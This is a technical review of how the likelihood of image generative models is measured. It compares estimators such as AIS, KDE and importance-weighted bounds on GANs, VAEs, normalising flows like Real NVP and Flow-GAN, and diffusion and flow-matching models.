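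Numerical error is unlikely to explain VAE-50's lead over GAN-50. GAN-50 has the largest BDMC gap, at only 10 nats. That gap was measured on simulated digits, and AIS may be less accurate on real ones, but its estimate for GAN-50 would have to be 364 nats too low for the two models to be level.

### How much the estimator matters

KDE and AIS rank the six models in the same order, except that KDE puts VAE-10 above VAE-50, while AIS puts it 286 nats below. Someone who used KDE would therefore still have concluded that VAEs beat GANs. KDE's more serious error is that it understates the differences between models. It puts all six within 149 nats of one another, while AIS spreads them over 663. Moving from GMMN-10 to GMMN-50 gains 15 nats by KDE and 247 by AIS.

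KDE is least accurate for the best models. Its estimate differs from that of AIS by 640 nats for VAE-50 but only 69 for GAN-10. A decoder that can closely reproduce a digit does best with narrow noise, but KDE relies on random samples, which almost never land close enough to a test digit to give it much likelihood when the noise is narrow. When Wu and colleagues varied σ for GAN-50, the accuracy of KDE fell sharply at small values, so tuning σ by KDE tends to give values that are too large.

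Using more samples does little to improve KDE estimates. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of samples from 10,000 to 2 million on 100 digits simulated from GMMN-10, the estimates appeared to level off. AIS gave much better estimates in similar computing time. KDE is still used, however. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) fixes the bandwidth at 1 and calls the resulting score the de facto standard for evaluating generative models.

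The importance-weighted bound is much better than KDE, but even with 200,000 samples per image it is still 165 nats below the AIS estimate for VAE-50 and 219 below it for VAE-10. Gaps this large can reverse a comparison. The bound needs an encoder, which only the VAEs have, so a researcher might use it to score a VAE and use AIS to score a GAN. VAE-10 would then get 486 nats and GAN-50 would get 627, putting the GAN 141 nats ahead, although it is 78 nats behind when AIS is used for both.

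The importance-weighted bound is more accurate on black-and-white digits than on grey pixels. Wu and colleagues trained a separate VAE with the importance-weighted objective and used AIS to estimate its test log-likelihood at −85.62 nats. The bound gave −86.90 with 10,000 samples and −86.46 with 100,000. This error of about one nat is small compared with the errors on grey pixels, but it is still about half the difference between two of the leading models of the time on this benchmark.

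Looking at samples would not have answered the question either. Wu and colleagues could not see a difference in quality between samples from GAN-10 and GAN-50, although the models' log-likelihoods differ by 299 nats. They also could not easily distinguish GAN-50's samples after 200 passes through the training data from its samples after 1,000, although its log-likelihood had risen from 543.5 to 625.5 nats.

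### A small generalisation gap with a low score

VAE-50 scores 281 nats higher on training images than on test images, and VAE-10 scores 75 higher. The GANs and GMMNs score 2 to 22 nats lower on training images, but with only 100 training images, these smaller differences are within sampling error. GAN-50 could have a true gap of 20 or 30 nats, but not one as large as VAE-50's.

VAE-50 is the better model of new digits, because it scores far higher on held-out images than GAN-50 does on its own training images (620 nats). GAN-50 has a smaller gap between its training and held-out scores because it fits both sets of images badly.

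Wu and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that GANs do not memorise their training data. GAN-50's training and test curves stayed nearly identical throughout training, which would be unlikely if the generator came close to every training image but missed the test images. The curves are weaker evidence against a generator that copies only a few training images.

VAE-50's confidence interval is about as narrow for 100 training images as for 1,000 test images, so its scores must vary about a third as much across training images as across test images. The model fits nearly all its training digits well but fits some test digits poorly.

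### Encoder and decoder overfitting

Comparing AIS with the importance-weighted bound distinguishes overfitting in a VAE's encoder from overfitting in its decoder. During VAE-50's training, the importance-weighted bound on held-out images started to fall after about 200 passes through the data, while the AIS estimate held steady. The bound therefore fell because the encoder was becoming less accurate on new images, not because the density was getting worse. Anyone who stopped training at that point would have been reacting to an error in the bound.

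For the GMMNs, KDE was wrong in the opposite direction. It suggested that the models had stopped improving, but their AIS scores on training and validation data were still rising after 10,000 passes.

Wu and colleagues concluded that VAE-50's encoder overfits more than its decoder. That is right if overfitting means that held-out performance deteriorates. If it means a gap between training and test scores, the decoder also overfits substantially, because AIS, which does not need an accurate encoder, gives the 281-nat gap. Wu and colleagues report that the importance-weighted bound is off by at least 33 nats on training images, but they don't name the model. If that figure is for VAE-50, the encoder adds about 130 nats to the gap between training and test bounds, less than half of what the decoder contributes.

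Later experiments found less overfitting in the decoder. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* trained a VAE on black-and-white MNIST for 1,000 passes, and the test bound steadily worsened. It then fixed the decoder and trained a new encoder on the test images. With this encoder, the test bound barely worsened over training, so almost all the apparent overfitting came from the original encoder.

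*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using the better of AIS and the importance-weighted bound to estimate the likelihood. The encoder overfitted more than the decoder in all four VAEs tested. One had an enlarged encoder and another a more flexible family of distributions for $q(z\mid x)$. These two had similar validation log-likelihoods at the end, but the ELBO was clearly lower for the one with the large encoder, so ranking them by ELBO would have made one of two nearly equal densities look clearly worse. Enlarging the decoder made the density itself overfit more.

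The encoder can also affect the density the decoder learns, because the two networks train together. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) compared VAEs with ordinary and oversized encoders on MNIST, training each with 1, 8 or 64 importance samples. The oversized encoder lowered the bound on test log-likelihood by 2.1 to 3.3 nats. Most of that drop came from the bound becoming looser, but the estimated log-likelihood also fell by 0.5 to 0.8 nats.

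### Missing digits and missing styles

GANs often suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of data it should. Among 100 samples from GAN-50, Wu and colleagues counted 37 ones and a single two. Such an imbalance barely lowers the log-likelihood. If a model draws twos perfectly but only a tenth as often as it should, its density at every two is a tenth of the correct value, which lowers the log-likelihood there by $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. Twos make up about a tenth of the test set, so the average falls by only about 0.23 nats. Even if the frequency of every digit were wrong by a factor of ten, the average could not fall by more than 2.3 nats, so wrong digit frequencies can explain only a small part of VAE-50's 364-nat lead.

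A generator that cannot produce certain shapes at all loses far more. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and that the generator can get within 0.1 per pixel of most test digits but only within 0.2 of the rest. Each of the harder digits then costs an extra

$$\frac{784\,(0.2^2-0.1^2)}{2\times 0.1^2} = 1{,}176\ \text{nats}.$$

If 31% of the test digits were like this, the average would fall by 364 nats, as much as VAE-50's whole lead.

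To look for such gaps, Wu and colleagues used AIS to draw latent inputs from the approximate posterior for a given image and ran the decoder on them. Both VAEs reproduced almost every digit, missing only a few in the test set. The GANs and GMMNs failed on some digits from both the training and validation sets, and twos were the hardest. For many twos in the training set, GAN-10 returned a one, four, seven, eight or nine. GAN-50 always returned a two, though sometimes in a different style.

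A bad reconstruction could also mean that the Markov chains missed the right latent input. The BDMC gap for GAN-10 is below one nat, which suggests that the sampler works well, but this check covers only digits that GAN-10 can itself produce. Searching directly for the closest output, as Friedman and Weiss later did for larger GANs, would be a useful second check. Still, the chains work very well for VAE-10, which has the same decoder architecture, so it would be odd if they failed so often for GAN-10.

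### Is the Gaussian noise unfair to GANs?

A VAE trains with its noise model in place, while a GAN gets one only when someone wants to measure its likelihood. Wu and colleagues accepted that this could put GANs at a disadvantage. To find out how large it is, they let σ vary from image to image, choosing the best of five noise levels for each one:

| Model | Fixed σ, validation (nats) | Best σ for each image (nats) | Gain (nats) |
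|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-50 | 623.5 | 702.7 | 79.2 |
| GMMN-50 | 594.6 | 661.7 | 67.0 |
| GAN-10 | 316.6 | 368.6 | 52.0 |
| GMMN-10 | 332.4 | 371.3 | 39.0 |

Training images gained slightly more, up to 91 nats, and the paper summarises the effect as 30 to 100 nats. Choosing σ after seeing the image doesn't give a valid model, because the densities no longer integrate to one, but it does limit what a valid model could achieve. A noise distribution that is the same in all directions and has heavier tails than a Gaussian can be written as a mixture of Gaussians with different σ, and a mixture can't give an image more density than its best component. So, apart from error due to the coarse five-value grid, no such noise could raise GAN-50 much above 703 nats, while VAE-50 gets 991 with a single σ.

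This answers the objection only for noise that treats all pixels alike. Noise that adapts to the black border pixels helped a VAE a lot, and it could also raise a GAN's score by far more than 100 nats. To find out whether the VAE would still score higher, we would need to give both models noise that can differ between pixels.

Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, came close to such a test, and theirs is the nearest thing to a later replication. Their PresGAN adds Gaussian noise to the generator's output during training, with a separate σ for each pixel that it learns along with the generator. The discriminator sees real images with the same amount of noise, so it cannot pick out the fakes by their grain. PresGAN also has a training term that rewards high entropy, to discourage mode collapse. As their GAN baseline, Dieng and colleagues switched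 off the entropy reward but kept the learned noise. They compared both with a VAE that had the same decoder architecture, scoring all three with the same estimator:

| Model | MNIST, training | MNIST, test | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 3,484 | 3,408 | 1,979 | 1,666 |
| GAN with learned noise | 1,411 | 1,423 | 572 | 569 |
| PresGAN | 1,419 | 1,433 | 1,050 | 1,032 |

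These are log-likelihoods in nats, with the signs reversed because the paper reports negative log-likelihoods. They are not comparable with Wu and colleagues' figures, because the images are 32 by 32, the pixels run from −1 to 1 and the noise distribution is cut off at those limits. The paper's description of its evaluation also does not mention dequantisation. Without dequantisation, a small σ (the minimum allowed is 0.001) could inflate the scores for pixels that are always black.

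In the table, the VAE beats the GAN by 1,985 nats on MNIST and by 1,097 on CIFAR-10, so training the GAN with noise did not remove its disadvantage. Adding the entropy reward narrowed the gap by 463 nats on CIFAR-10 but by only 9 on MNIST. Dieng and colleagues say that training and test scores differ very little for all methods. This is true of the GANs, but the VAE's scores differ by 313 nats on CIFAR-10.

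The estimator weakens this evidence. Dieng and colleagues used importance sampling with 2,000 samples per image. They centred the proposal on the most probable latent input they could find and took its spread from an encoder fitted after training. They found that this encoder's spread was far too narrow for the GAN, which makes importance sampling less reliable. They widened the proposal slightly and left a better solution to future work. The estimates are lower bounds, and without an upper bound we can't tell how loose they are. They are probably looser for the GAN than for the VAE, so the true margin may be smaller than the one in the table.

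On MNIST, the GAN produced all ten digits but still had a lower held-out likelihood than the VAE, so Dieng and colleagues concluded that mode collapse alone does not explain the difference. But counting digit classes is too coarse a test to support that conclusion. Wrong class proportions lower the log-likelihood by a few nats at most, and the count would not detect the loss of styles seen in Wu and colleagues' reconstructions.

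### Modern GANs on photographs

The GANs of 2016 produced rough digits, but later ones produce images that are hard to tell from real photographs. Friedman and Weiss measured the likelihood of several of these later GANs using AIS, with Gaussian noise matched to the reconstruction error. They compared the results with published figures for Glow, a normalising flow, and for two diffusion models, DDPM++ and VDM. AFHQ is a set of animal faces.

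| Data | Model | FID (lower is better) | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM++ | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Glow | – | 3.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN-DiffAug | 8.7 | 6.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL | 1.88 | 7.27 |
| ImageNet | VDM | – | 3.40 |
| ImageNet | Glow | – | 3.81 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | 1.94 | 7.29 |
| ImageNet | BigGAN | 8.54 | 7.59 |
| AFHQ | StyleGAN2-ADA | 3.55 | 7.75 |

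On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has the best FID in the table and the worst likelihood. VAEs have likelihoods similar to those of the flow and the diffusion model. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) lists published CIFAR-10 results for VAEs, ranging from 3.11 bits per dimension for a 2016 model to 2.73 for a 2024 model. BigGAN-DiffAug, at 6.68, is worse than the 2016 VAE by about 7,600 nats per image.

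Friedman and Weiss used much shorter AIS runs than Wu and colleagues, with 4 chains and 500 intermediate distributions. They plotted the estimates for random CIFAR-10 test images against the number of steps, and most had settled by 500. Short runs make a GAN look worse than it is, but they can have lowered the two CIFAR-10 GANs' scores only slightly. The likelihood is an average over latent inputs, so it cannot exceed the Gaussian density at the best input, and both GANs' AIS scores are only about 0.12 bits per dimension below that limit. Even perfect sampling could not raise the scores by more than that, unless the search for the closest output missed much better ones. The scores of the ImageNet BigGAN and the AFHQ model are 0.6 to 0.7 bits below their limits, so AIS error could be larger for them.

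The noise model limits the comparison far more. To reach Glow's 3.35 bits per dimension with spherical Gaussian noise, a GAN would have to reproduce each unseen photograph with a typical error of at most 2.5 grey levels per pixel. The actual errors are about 23 for BigGAN-DiffAug and 34 for StyleGAN-XL. This requirement does not apply to flows, diffusion models and the best VAEs, because they learn the distribution of the pixel values instead of adding equal noise to a finished image. They also use their own dequantisation and methods of computing or bounding the likelihood.

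The gap would be much smaller in a comparison on equal terms. Dieng and colleagues compared a VAE with GANs on CIFAR-10 using the same architecture and estimator, and the VAE led by 1,097 nats, or about 0.5 bits per dimension. The gap between the GANs here and the published VAEs is 3.6 bits per dimension or more. Dieng and colleagues used small networks and a weak estimator, so 0.5 is not a reliable figure for modern models. But it suggests that much of the difference in the table reflects how each model treats fine pixel detail, not how much it has learned about photographs.

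The comparison between GANs is more reliable because they share a protocol, and Friedman and Weiss make their strongest case for using the score this way. Few people had measured the likelihood of GANs with good FID scores before them, and nobody seems to have published a replication of their figures since.

### Densities for unfamiliar images

Friedman and Weiss also computed log-likelihoods under a StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of blue herons. They scored unseen heron photographs, house numbers from the SVHN dataset and single-colour rectangles. The house numbers and rectangles got higher log-likelihoods than the herons. Within a class, images with large flat areas and low contrast scored highest, and log-likelihood fell as the variation within small patches rose.

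This happens because these scores depend mainly on how closely the generator can match an image, and a flat image is easy to match. When Friedman and Weiss searched for the heron GAN's closest output to a photograph of a sports car, they got the background without the car. The remaining error was about as large as for real herons. A classifier that trained one GAN per class and assigned each image to the class whose GAN gave it the highest likelihood did worse than one that used the class of the most similar training image.

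A model can be correct and still assign high density to strange images, because in many dimensions the points with the highest density can be so few that the model practically never generates them. Friedman and Weiss therefore tested for typicality, meaning whether a set of images has about the same average log-likelihood as the model's own samples. They used generated images to find the normal range of this average for sets of 50, and the training images fell outside it for every GAN.

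This result may depend on whether Friedman and Weiss added noise to the generated images. A true sample from the noisy model is a generated image plus noise, but their description mentions only generating images from the GAN. A clean image is at the centre of its Gaussian, so it scores half a nat per dimension higher than a noisy one, which is 1,536 nats for a CIFAR-10 image. Since σ equals the typical error on training images, those images lie about as far from the generator's outputs as noisy samples do. If they scored clean images, the noisy model's own samples could also have failed the test.

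Other generative models, like GANs, tend to assign higher density to flat images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their density under several kinds of model and compared these rankings with a ranking by how well each image compresses as a JPEG file. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT, both autoregressive models, and 0.76 for a diffusion model. Training data had little influence on the order. When Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on a single complicated photograph, its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the fully trained model. Models with excellent held-out likelihoods thus share the bias that Friedman and Weiss found in GANs, so this bias cannot explain why GANs score so much worse on ordinary photographs.

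## What happens when one network is trained both ways and its likelihood is exact?

In 2017, two groups of researchers used a normalising flow, which has an exact density, as the generator, so they needed neither the added noise nor the estimator. They could train the same network by maximum likelihood and as a GAN, and score both versions in the same way. On photographs, the GAN-trained version scored worse than a model that assigns every image the same probability.

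### An invertible generator

Let $G$ be a generator that turns a latent input $z$ into an image $x$, and let $f$ be its inverse. The change-of-variables formula gives the log-density of any image:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the log-density of the latent input that produces $x$. The second term contains the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $f$, whose determinant is the factor by which $f$ changes a small volume around $x$. If $G$ squeezes a region of latent space into a hundredth of its volume, the density there rises a hundredfold.

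Most networks have no inverse, and the determinant of a matrix with thousands of rows is slow to compute. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density Estimation Using Real NVP*, solved both problems with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves $x_1$ unchanged and replaces $x_2$ with

$$y_2=x_2\odot\exp(s(x_1))+t(x_1),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. To undo the layer, subtract $t(x_1)$ and divide by $\exp(s(x_1))$. The networks $s$ and $t$ never have to be inverted, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes. The layer's Jacobian is triangular, which makes its log-determinant simply the sum of the outputs of $s$. Later layers change the parts that earlier ones left alone. Real NVP reached 3.49 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 when trained by maximum likelihood.

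The latent input must have as many dimensions as the image, so the zero-volume argument against ordinary GANs does not apply.

### Faces with a negative code length

In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) trained Real NVP generators on 32 by 32 pixel photographs of celebrities, dequantised with uniform noise. They trained each architecture by maximum likelihood and as a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). In a WGAN, a network called the critic estimates the earth mover's distance between real and generated images, and the generator learns to reduce it.

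After likelihood training, the deepest network, with 19 coupling transformations, had a negative log-likelihood of 4.27 bits per dimension on validation images and 4.35 on its own samples. After WGAN training, its negative log-likelihood on real images was far above the uniform model's 8 bits per dimension, although its faces looked more coherent. The value rose during WGAN training on both training and validation images. All 19,867 validation images scored badly, so a few outliers cannot explain the average. But the same network averaged −1.12 bits per dimension on its own samples.

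The figure of −1.12 bits per dimension can be negative because the generator's outputs are continuous values without dequantisation noise, so their density can exceed one. A model's average negative log-likelihood on its own samples is its differential entropy, which is $\log_2 V$ bits for a distribution spread evenly over a volume $V$. Over 3,072 dimensions, the total is −3,441 bits, which corresponds to a volume of about $10^{-1036}$, where 1 is the volume of the cube that dequantisation assigns to a single integer image. The likelihood-trained network's 4.35 bits per dimension correspond to about $10^{4023}$ such cubes.

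Danihelka and colleagues found that the WGAN generator's Jacobian had low rank, so its images varied appreciably in some directions and hardly at all in many others. In those many directions, the distribution was thinner than the 0.46 grey levels that −1.12 bits would mean if spread equally over all dimensions.

Running the network backwards on real images infers their latent inputs, which should follow the standard Gaussian prior if the model fits. For the first two of the 3,072 latent variables, the standard deviations were 1.06 and 1.03 in the likelihood-trained network, and 3.95 and 8.96 in the WGAN-trained one. Each latent variable adds half its squared value to the negative log-likelihood in nats, so these two alone add about 49 nats per real image for the WGAN-trained network, compared with 1 nat for one of its own samples.

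### What noise does to a thin distribution

A calculation in a single direction shows why the exact score and a score with added noise can disagree so much. Suppose real images follow a zero-mean Gaussian in this direction with standard deviation 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 2.5 grey levels, and the generator's images follow one with standard deviation $\epsilon$. The table gives the expected log-density in nats, with noise of $\sigma=0.1$ in the last column.

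| $\epsilon$ | Real images, exact | Own samples, exact | Real images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 3.19 | 3.19 | 1.374 |
| 0.001 | −44.0 | 5.49 | 1.379 |
| 0.0001 | −4,992 | 7.79 | 1.379 |

As the generator gets thinner, its own samples score better and real images score far worse. A single direction that is a hundred times too thin lowers the score of real images by almost 5,000 nats. With the noise added, the thin generators score slightly higher than the correct one, because the noise adds more width than they lack. Tuning $\sigma$ would not expose the error, because at $\sigma=0.01$ the thinnest generator would score 3.19 nats, as if it were correct.

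WGAN training also barely penalises thin distributions, because the earth mover's distance between the correct distribution and the thinnest one is only 0.008, or 2 grey levels. Danihelka and colleagues suggest that a more powerful critic may be needed to detect that the pixels are too strongly correlated. They also got near-infinite negative log-likelihoods from a GAN trained with the original Jensen–Shannon objective, so the problem is not specific to WGANs.

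Likelihood training penalises thinness directly. The log-determinant of $f$ is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values, which are the factors by which $f$ stretches space in different directions. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) points out that the logarithm is steepest near zero, so the objective strongly discourages very small values. The prior term discourages very large ones by keeping latent inputs near the origin. The inverse of a thin generator has very large singular values, which send real images far from the origin. *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows* (2023) derives a GAN objective from likelihood and obtains the WGAN objective plus a reward for the generator's entropy, which ordinary WGAN training lacks.

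### Three ways to train Flow-GAN

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, added a third kind of training. Their hybrid objective is the WGAN objective minus $\lambda$ times the average log-likelihood of the training data. The generator minimises it, so setting $\lambda$ to zero gives a plain GAN and a very large $\lambda$ gives maximum likelihood. On CIFAR-10 they used Real NVP with $\lambda=1$, and compared the exact cost with a KDE from 5,000 samples:

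| Training | Exact (bits per dimension) | KDE (bits per dimension) | Best Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 7.82 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 8.28 | 5.76 |
| Hybrid | 4.21 | 7.79 | 3.90 |

Maximum likelihood beats adversarial training by 4.99 bits per dimension on the exact score, or about 10,600 nats per image. KDE shrinks that lead to 980 nats and ranks the hybrid first, although the hybrid's exact score is 1,427 nats worse than maximum likelihood's. The intervals on the KDE scores are only ±0.002 bits, so they don't reflect this error. KDE also overestimates the adversarial model's likelihood by 0.25 bits per dimension.

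The likelihood and Inception score in a row can come from different points in training. Grover and colleagues took the likelihood from the checkpoint that scored best on validation data, and the Inception score from the best value reached at any time. This matters most for the adversarial model, because its likelihood kept getting worse as training continued. Its CIFAR-10 learning curve is plotted on a logarithmic axis labelled from a thousand to a million bits per dimension. The network with the Inception score of 5.76 therefore probably had a far worse likelihood than 8.53 bits per dimension.

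The version published in 2018 keeps the exact figures in this table but drops the KDE column. It adds a comparison on MNIST that includes AIS, using the checkpoints with the best MODE score. The MODE score is a variant of the Inception score that also checks whether the classes appear in the right proportions. The generator for MNIST was NICE, a simpler flow whose coupling layers shift values without rescaling them. These are the log-likelihoods from both versions, in nats, so higher is better:

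| Training | Exact, best likelihood checkpoint | KDE, same checkpoint | Exact, best MODE checkpoint | AIS, same checkpoint | KDE, same checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3,335 | 160 | 3,288 | 2,584 | 167 |
| Adversarial | 1,604 | −486 | −26,350 | 2,916 | 3 |
| Hybrid | 3,343 | 64 | 3,122 | 2,703 | 206 |

The caption in the 2017 version gives the unit as bits per dimension, but the text uses nats, and only nats make sense. A log-likelihood of 3,335 nats corresponds to 1.86 bits per dimension for 8-bit pixels.

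The choice of checkpoint changes the adversarial model's exact log-likelihood by almost 28,000 nats. Its negative log-likelihood is 5.0 bits per dimension at the checkpoint where it is lowest, well below the uniform model's 8, but 56 at the checkpoint with the best samples.

Whether hybrid training beats maximum likelihood also depends on the choice of checkpoint. The hybrid is 8 nats ahead at the likelihood checkpoints and 166 nats behind at the MODE checkpoints. Grover and colleagues suggest that the adversarial term may act as a regulariser, but the 8-nat lead is weak evidence for that because they give no interval for the exact scores and trained the maximum-likelihood model with a different batch size and learning rate. The hybrid's advantage in sample quality is much clearer. Its MODE score is 9.37, compared with 7.42 for maximum likelihood and 9.24 for plain adversarial training.

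### How can AIS be wrong by 29,000 nats?

At the MODE checkpoints, AIS reverses the exact likelihood's ranking of the three models. It puts the adversarial model 29,266 nats above its exact score, although a large overestimate from AIS should be practically impossible. Grover and colleagues conclude that AIS and KDE can be poor approximations of the true log-likelihood.

That is true of the flow's own density, but AIS gives a stochastic lower bound on the likelihood of the generator *with Gaussian noise added*, which can be far higher than the generator's own likelihood. Danihelka and colleagues had already warned that AIS with a fixed noise level would not reveal the thinness they found.

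The noise in this test must have been small. A Gaussian in 784 dimensions has a peak log-density of at least 2,916 nats only if $\sigma$ is at most 0.0097, or 2.5 grey levels, and averaging such Gaussians over latent inputs cannot raise the density above that peak. If the AIS runs are sound and used one $\sigma$ for all images, barely visible noise was enough to raise the log-likelihood from −26,350 nats to at least 2,916.

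For the likelihood-trained model, the AIS estimate is 703 nats too low. The model's density already had about the right width, so adding noise makes it too wide, and AIS may also have missed some of the probability. The adversarial model's 332-nat lead in the AIS estimates is therefore poor evidence that it is the better model, even with noise added.

The same distinction explains why GAN-50 got a respectable 627 nats when Wu and colleagues scored it, also with added noise. In the main comparisons, adversarial training does worse than likelihood training on both kinds of score, but the size of the gap depends on which distribution is scored.

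### The shape of the generator

To find the cause of the poor likelihoods, Grover and colleagues computed the Jacobian of each MNIST generator at 64 random latent inputs. The singular values lay in a narrow range after likelihood training but were spread over many orders of magnitude after adversarial training. The average log-determinants were −4,170 for maximum likelihood, −5,184 for the hybrid and −15,588 for adversarial training. The adversarial generator shrinks volumes by 11,418 nats more than the likelihood-trained one, an average factor of about 2 million in each of the 784 dimensions. NICE's coupling layers preserve volume, so all the shrinkage comes from one layer that multiplies each latent variable by a learned constant.

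Grover and colleagues interpret this as a sign of mode collapse. But the Jacobian only describes how images change when the latent input changes slightly. A generator can produce every kind of digit and still spread its samples far too narrowly around each one. The adversarial model's MODE score of 9.24 suggests that this happened, because the maximum for ten equally common classes is 10.

They also argue that the adversarial models were not simply memorising, since training and validation likelihoods stayed close together. But close likelihoods don't rule out memorisation when the generator's distribution is this narrow, because dequantisation adds noise to the training images too, which moves them off that distribution. Even a generator that reproduced its training images perfectly could give their noisy versions a very low likelihood. Danihelka and colleagues also saw training and validation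 likelihoods overlap, but a separate critic, trained only for evaluation, detected overfitting.

### A mixture that copies the training set

Adversarial training does not aim for high likelihood, but good sample scores do not require a likelihood as low as the GAN's. Grover and colleagues showed this with a simple baseline that places a Gaussian on every training image, all with the same weight and width. For a range of widths, this mixture beat the adversarial model on both held-out likelihood and sample scores such as the Inception score. The mixture is useless as a source of new images because its samples are training images with some noise, but the sample scores do not penalise copying.

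The 2017 version makes the stronger claim that one such mixture also beats the best likelihood the GAN reached at any point, which conflicts with the 1,604 nats in its own MNIST results. To match that figure, the mixture would need training digits within about 8 grey levels per pixel of the test digits. The 243 nats that Theis and colleagues obtained from 10,000 real training images imply a distance of about 45 grey levels, and using all 50,000 images would not close that gap. The 2018 version compares the mixture with the checkpoint that has the best samples, whose −26,350 nats are easy to beat.

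### What does the design isolate?

Both versions use the same invertible network, so they have the same architecture, latent dimension and kind of density, and their likelihoods are computed in the same way. Their likelihoods on photographs differ by far more than the remaining differences in training settings could explain. This is strong evidence that adversarial training itself can produce a distribution with a very poor likelihood.

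The Flow-GAN results are weaker evidence about the best GANs, because invertible networks make unusual generators. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019) lists Inception scores of up to 8.2 for ordinary GANs on CIFAR-10, well above Flow-GAN's 5.76. Thinness is not peculiar to flows, though. When Grover and colleagues trained standard, non-invertible generators with as many latent variables as pixels, the singular values of the generators' Jacobians also shifted towards zero.

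Calling the likelihood exact also assumes exact arithmetic. Behrmann and colleagues showed that rounding errors can make an invertible network impossible to invert in practice. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but its inverse returned infinite values for every random-noise image they tried. In the Flow-GAN setting, networks with NICE's type of coupling layer became unstable only under purely adversarial training. A figure like −26,350 nats therefore reliably indicates a very bad fit, but its exact size may not be reliable.

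Whether the exact score is the right one depends on its use. The thinness of the generator's distribution is a real defect for lossless compression, but it may not matter at all for making pictures. Suppose a generator draws integer images from exactly the right distribution, then adds jitter with a standard deviation of 0.01 grey levels. Its pictures are perfect after rounding, but its exact negative log-likelihood on uniformly dequantised images would be about 600 bits per dimension, because the jitter does not match the dequantisation noise. Huang and colleagues cite both 2017 studies in arguing that lossless compression figures for GANs do not reflect their true performance.

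Lucas and colleagues bounded the likelihood of an ordinary GAN by keeping its generator fixed and training an encoder and a single noise level for it. The bound was 7.0 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.4 for a VAE with a similar convolutional architecture. With noise added, the GAN does better than a uniform density but is 2.6 bits per dimension worse than the VAE. Part of that gap may come from a looser bound for the GAN, and the VAE also had extra latent variables in its intermediate layers.

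They also found that the conflict between likelihood and sample quality came partly from the model's design. A VAE-style model with Gaussian outputs, trained on both objectives, reached 4.4 bits and an Inception score of 5.1. Passing its output through a small invertible network improved the likelihood to 3.9 bits, better than their VAE's, and the Inception score to 7.1, better than their GAN's.

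The poor samples from likelihood training in 2017 were also largely due to the networks of the time. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a flow from Transformer blocks, trained it by maximum likelihood and obtained samples comparable to those of diffusion models. It was also the first model to achieve less than 3 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept the likelihood objective and reported competitive results at up to 256 by 256 pixels. But the best likelihoods and the best pictures still come from different training runs. Zhai and colleagues add uniform noise one grey level wide to the training images to measure likelihood. For good samples, they use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 6 grey levels and remove it from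 the generated images afterwards.

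## Which diffusion and flow-based generators still have a likelihood that can be computed?

Diffusion and flow-matching models that build an image in many small steps have a likelihood that can be computed, but doing so takes hundreds or thousands of network evaluations per image. Versions compressed into one or a few steps usually have no computable likelihood. Since late 2025, researchers have tried to restore it by training the network to predict its own log-density.

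### The variational bound

A diffusion model is a VAE with many layers of latent variables and an encoder that has nothing to learn, because the encoder only adds noise. Let $y_1,\dots,y_T$ be noisier and noisier versions of an image $x$, let $q$ be the noising process and let $p$ be the learned reversal. The ELBO then becomes

$$\log p(x)\ge \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x\mid y_1)]-\sum_{k=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y_{k-1}\mid y_k,x)\,\|\,p(y_{k-1}\mid y_k)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y_T\mid x)\,\|\,p(y_T)\big).$$

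Each term in the sum measures how much the model's distribution for the slightly cleaner image differs from the correct one at one noise level. Both distributions are Gaussian. If they have the same variance $\tau_k^2$, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\tau_k^2$, so the network's denoising errors determine the bound. The final term is close to zero because after enough noise all images look alike.

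Ai, He and colleagues (2025) say in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-Based Models* that summing the bound takes hundreds to thousands of network passes per image. The fixed encoder cannot overfit, which removes one problem VAEs have on held-out images, but the bound can still be loose.

### The deterministic flow

Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity $v(x,t)$, the direction and speed at which a point should move at time $t$ on its way from noise ($t=0$) to data ($t=1$). Training draws a noise sample $x_0$ and an image $x_1$, mixes them into $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$, and fits $v(x_t,t)$ to the difference $x_1-x_0$. To generate an image, a solver starts from fresh noise and follows the velocity. The position and the log-density change together:

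$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=v(x_t,t),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(x_t)=-\nabla\cdot v(x_t,t).$$

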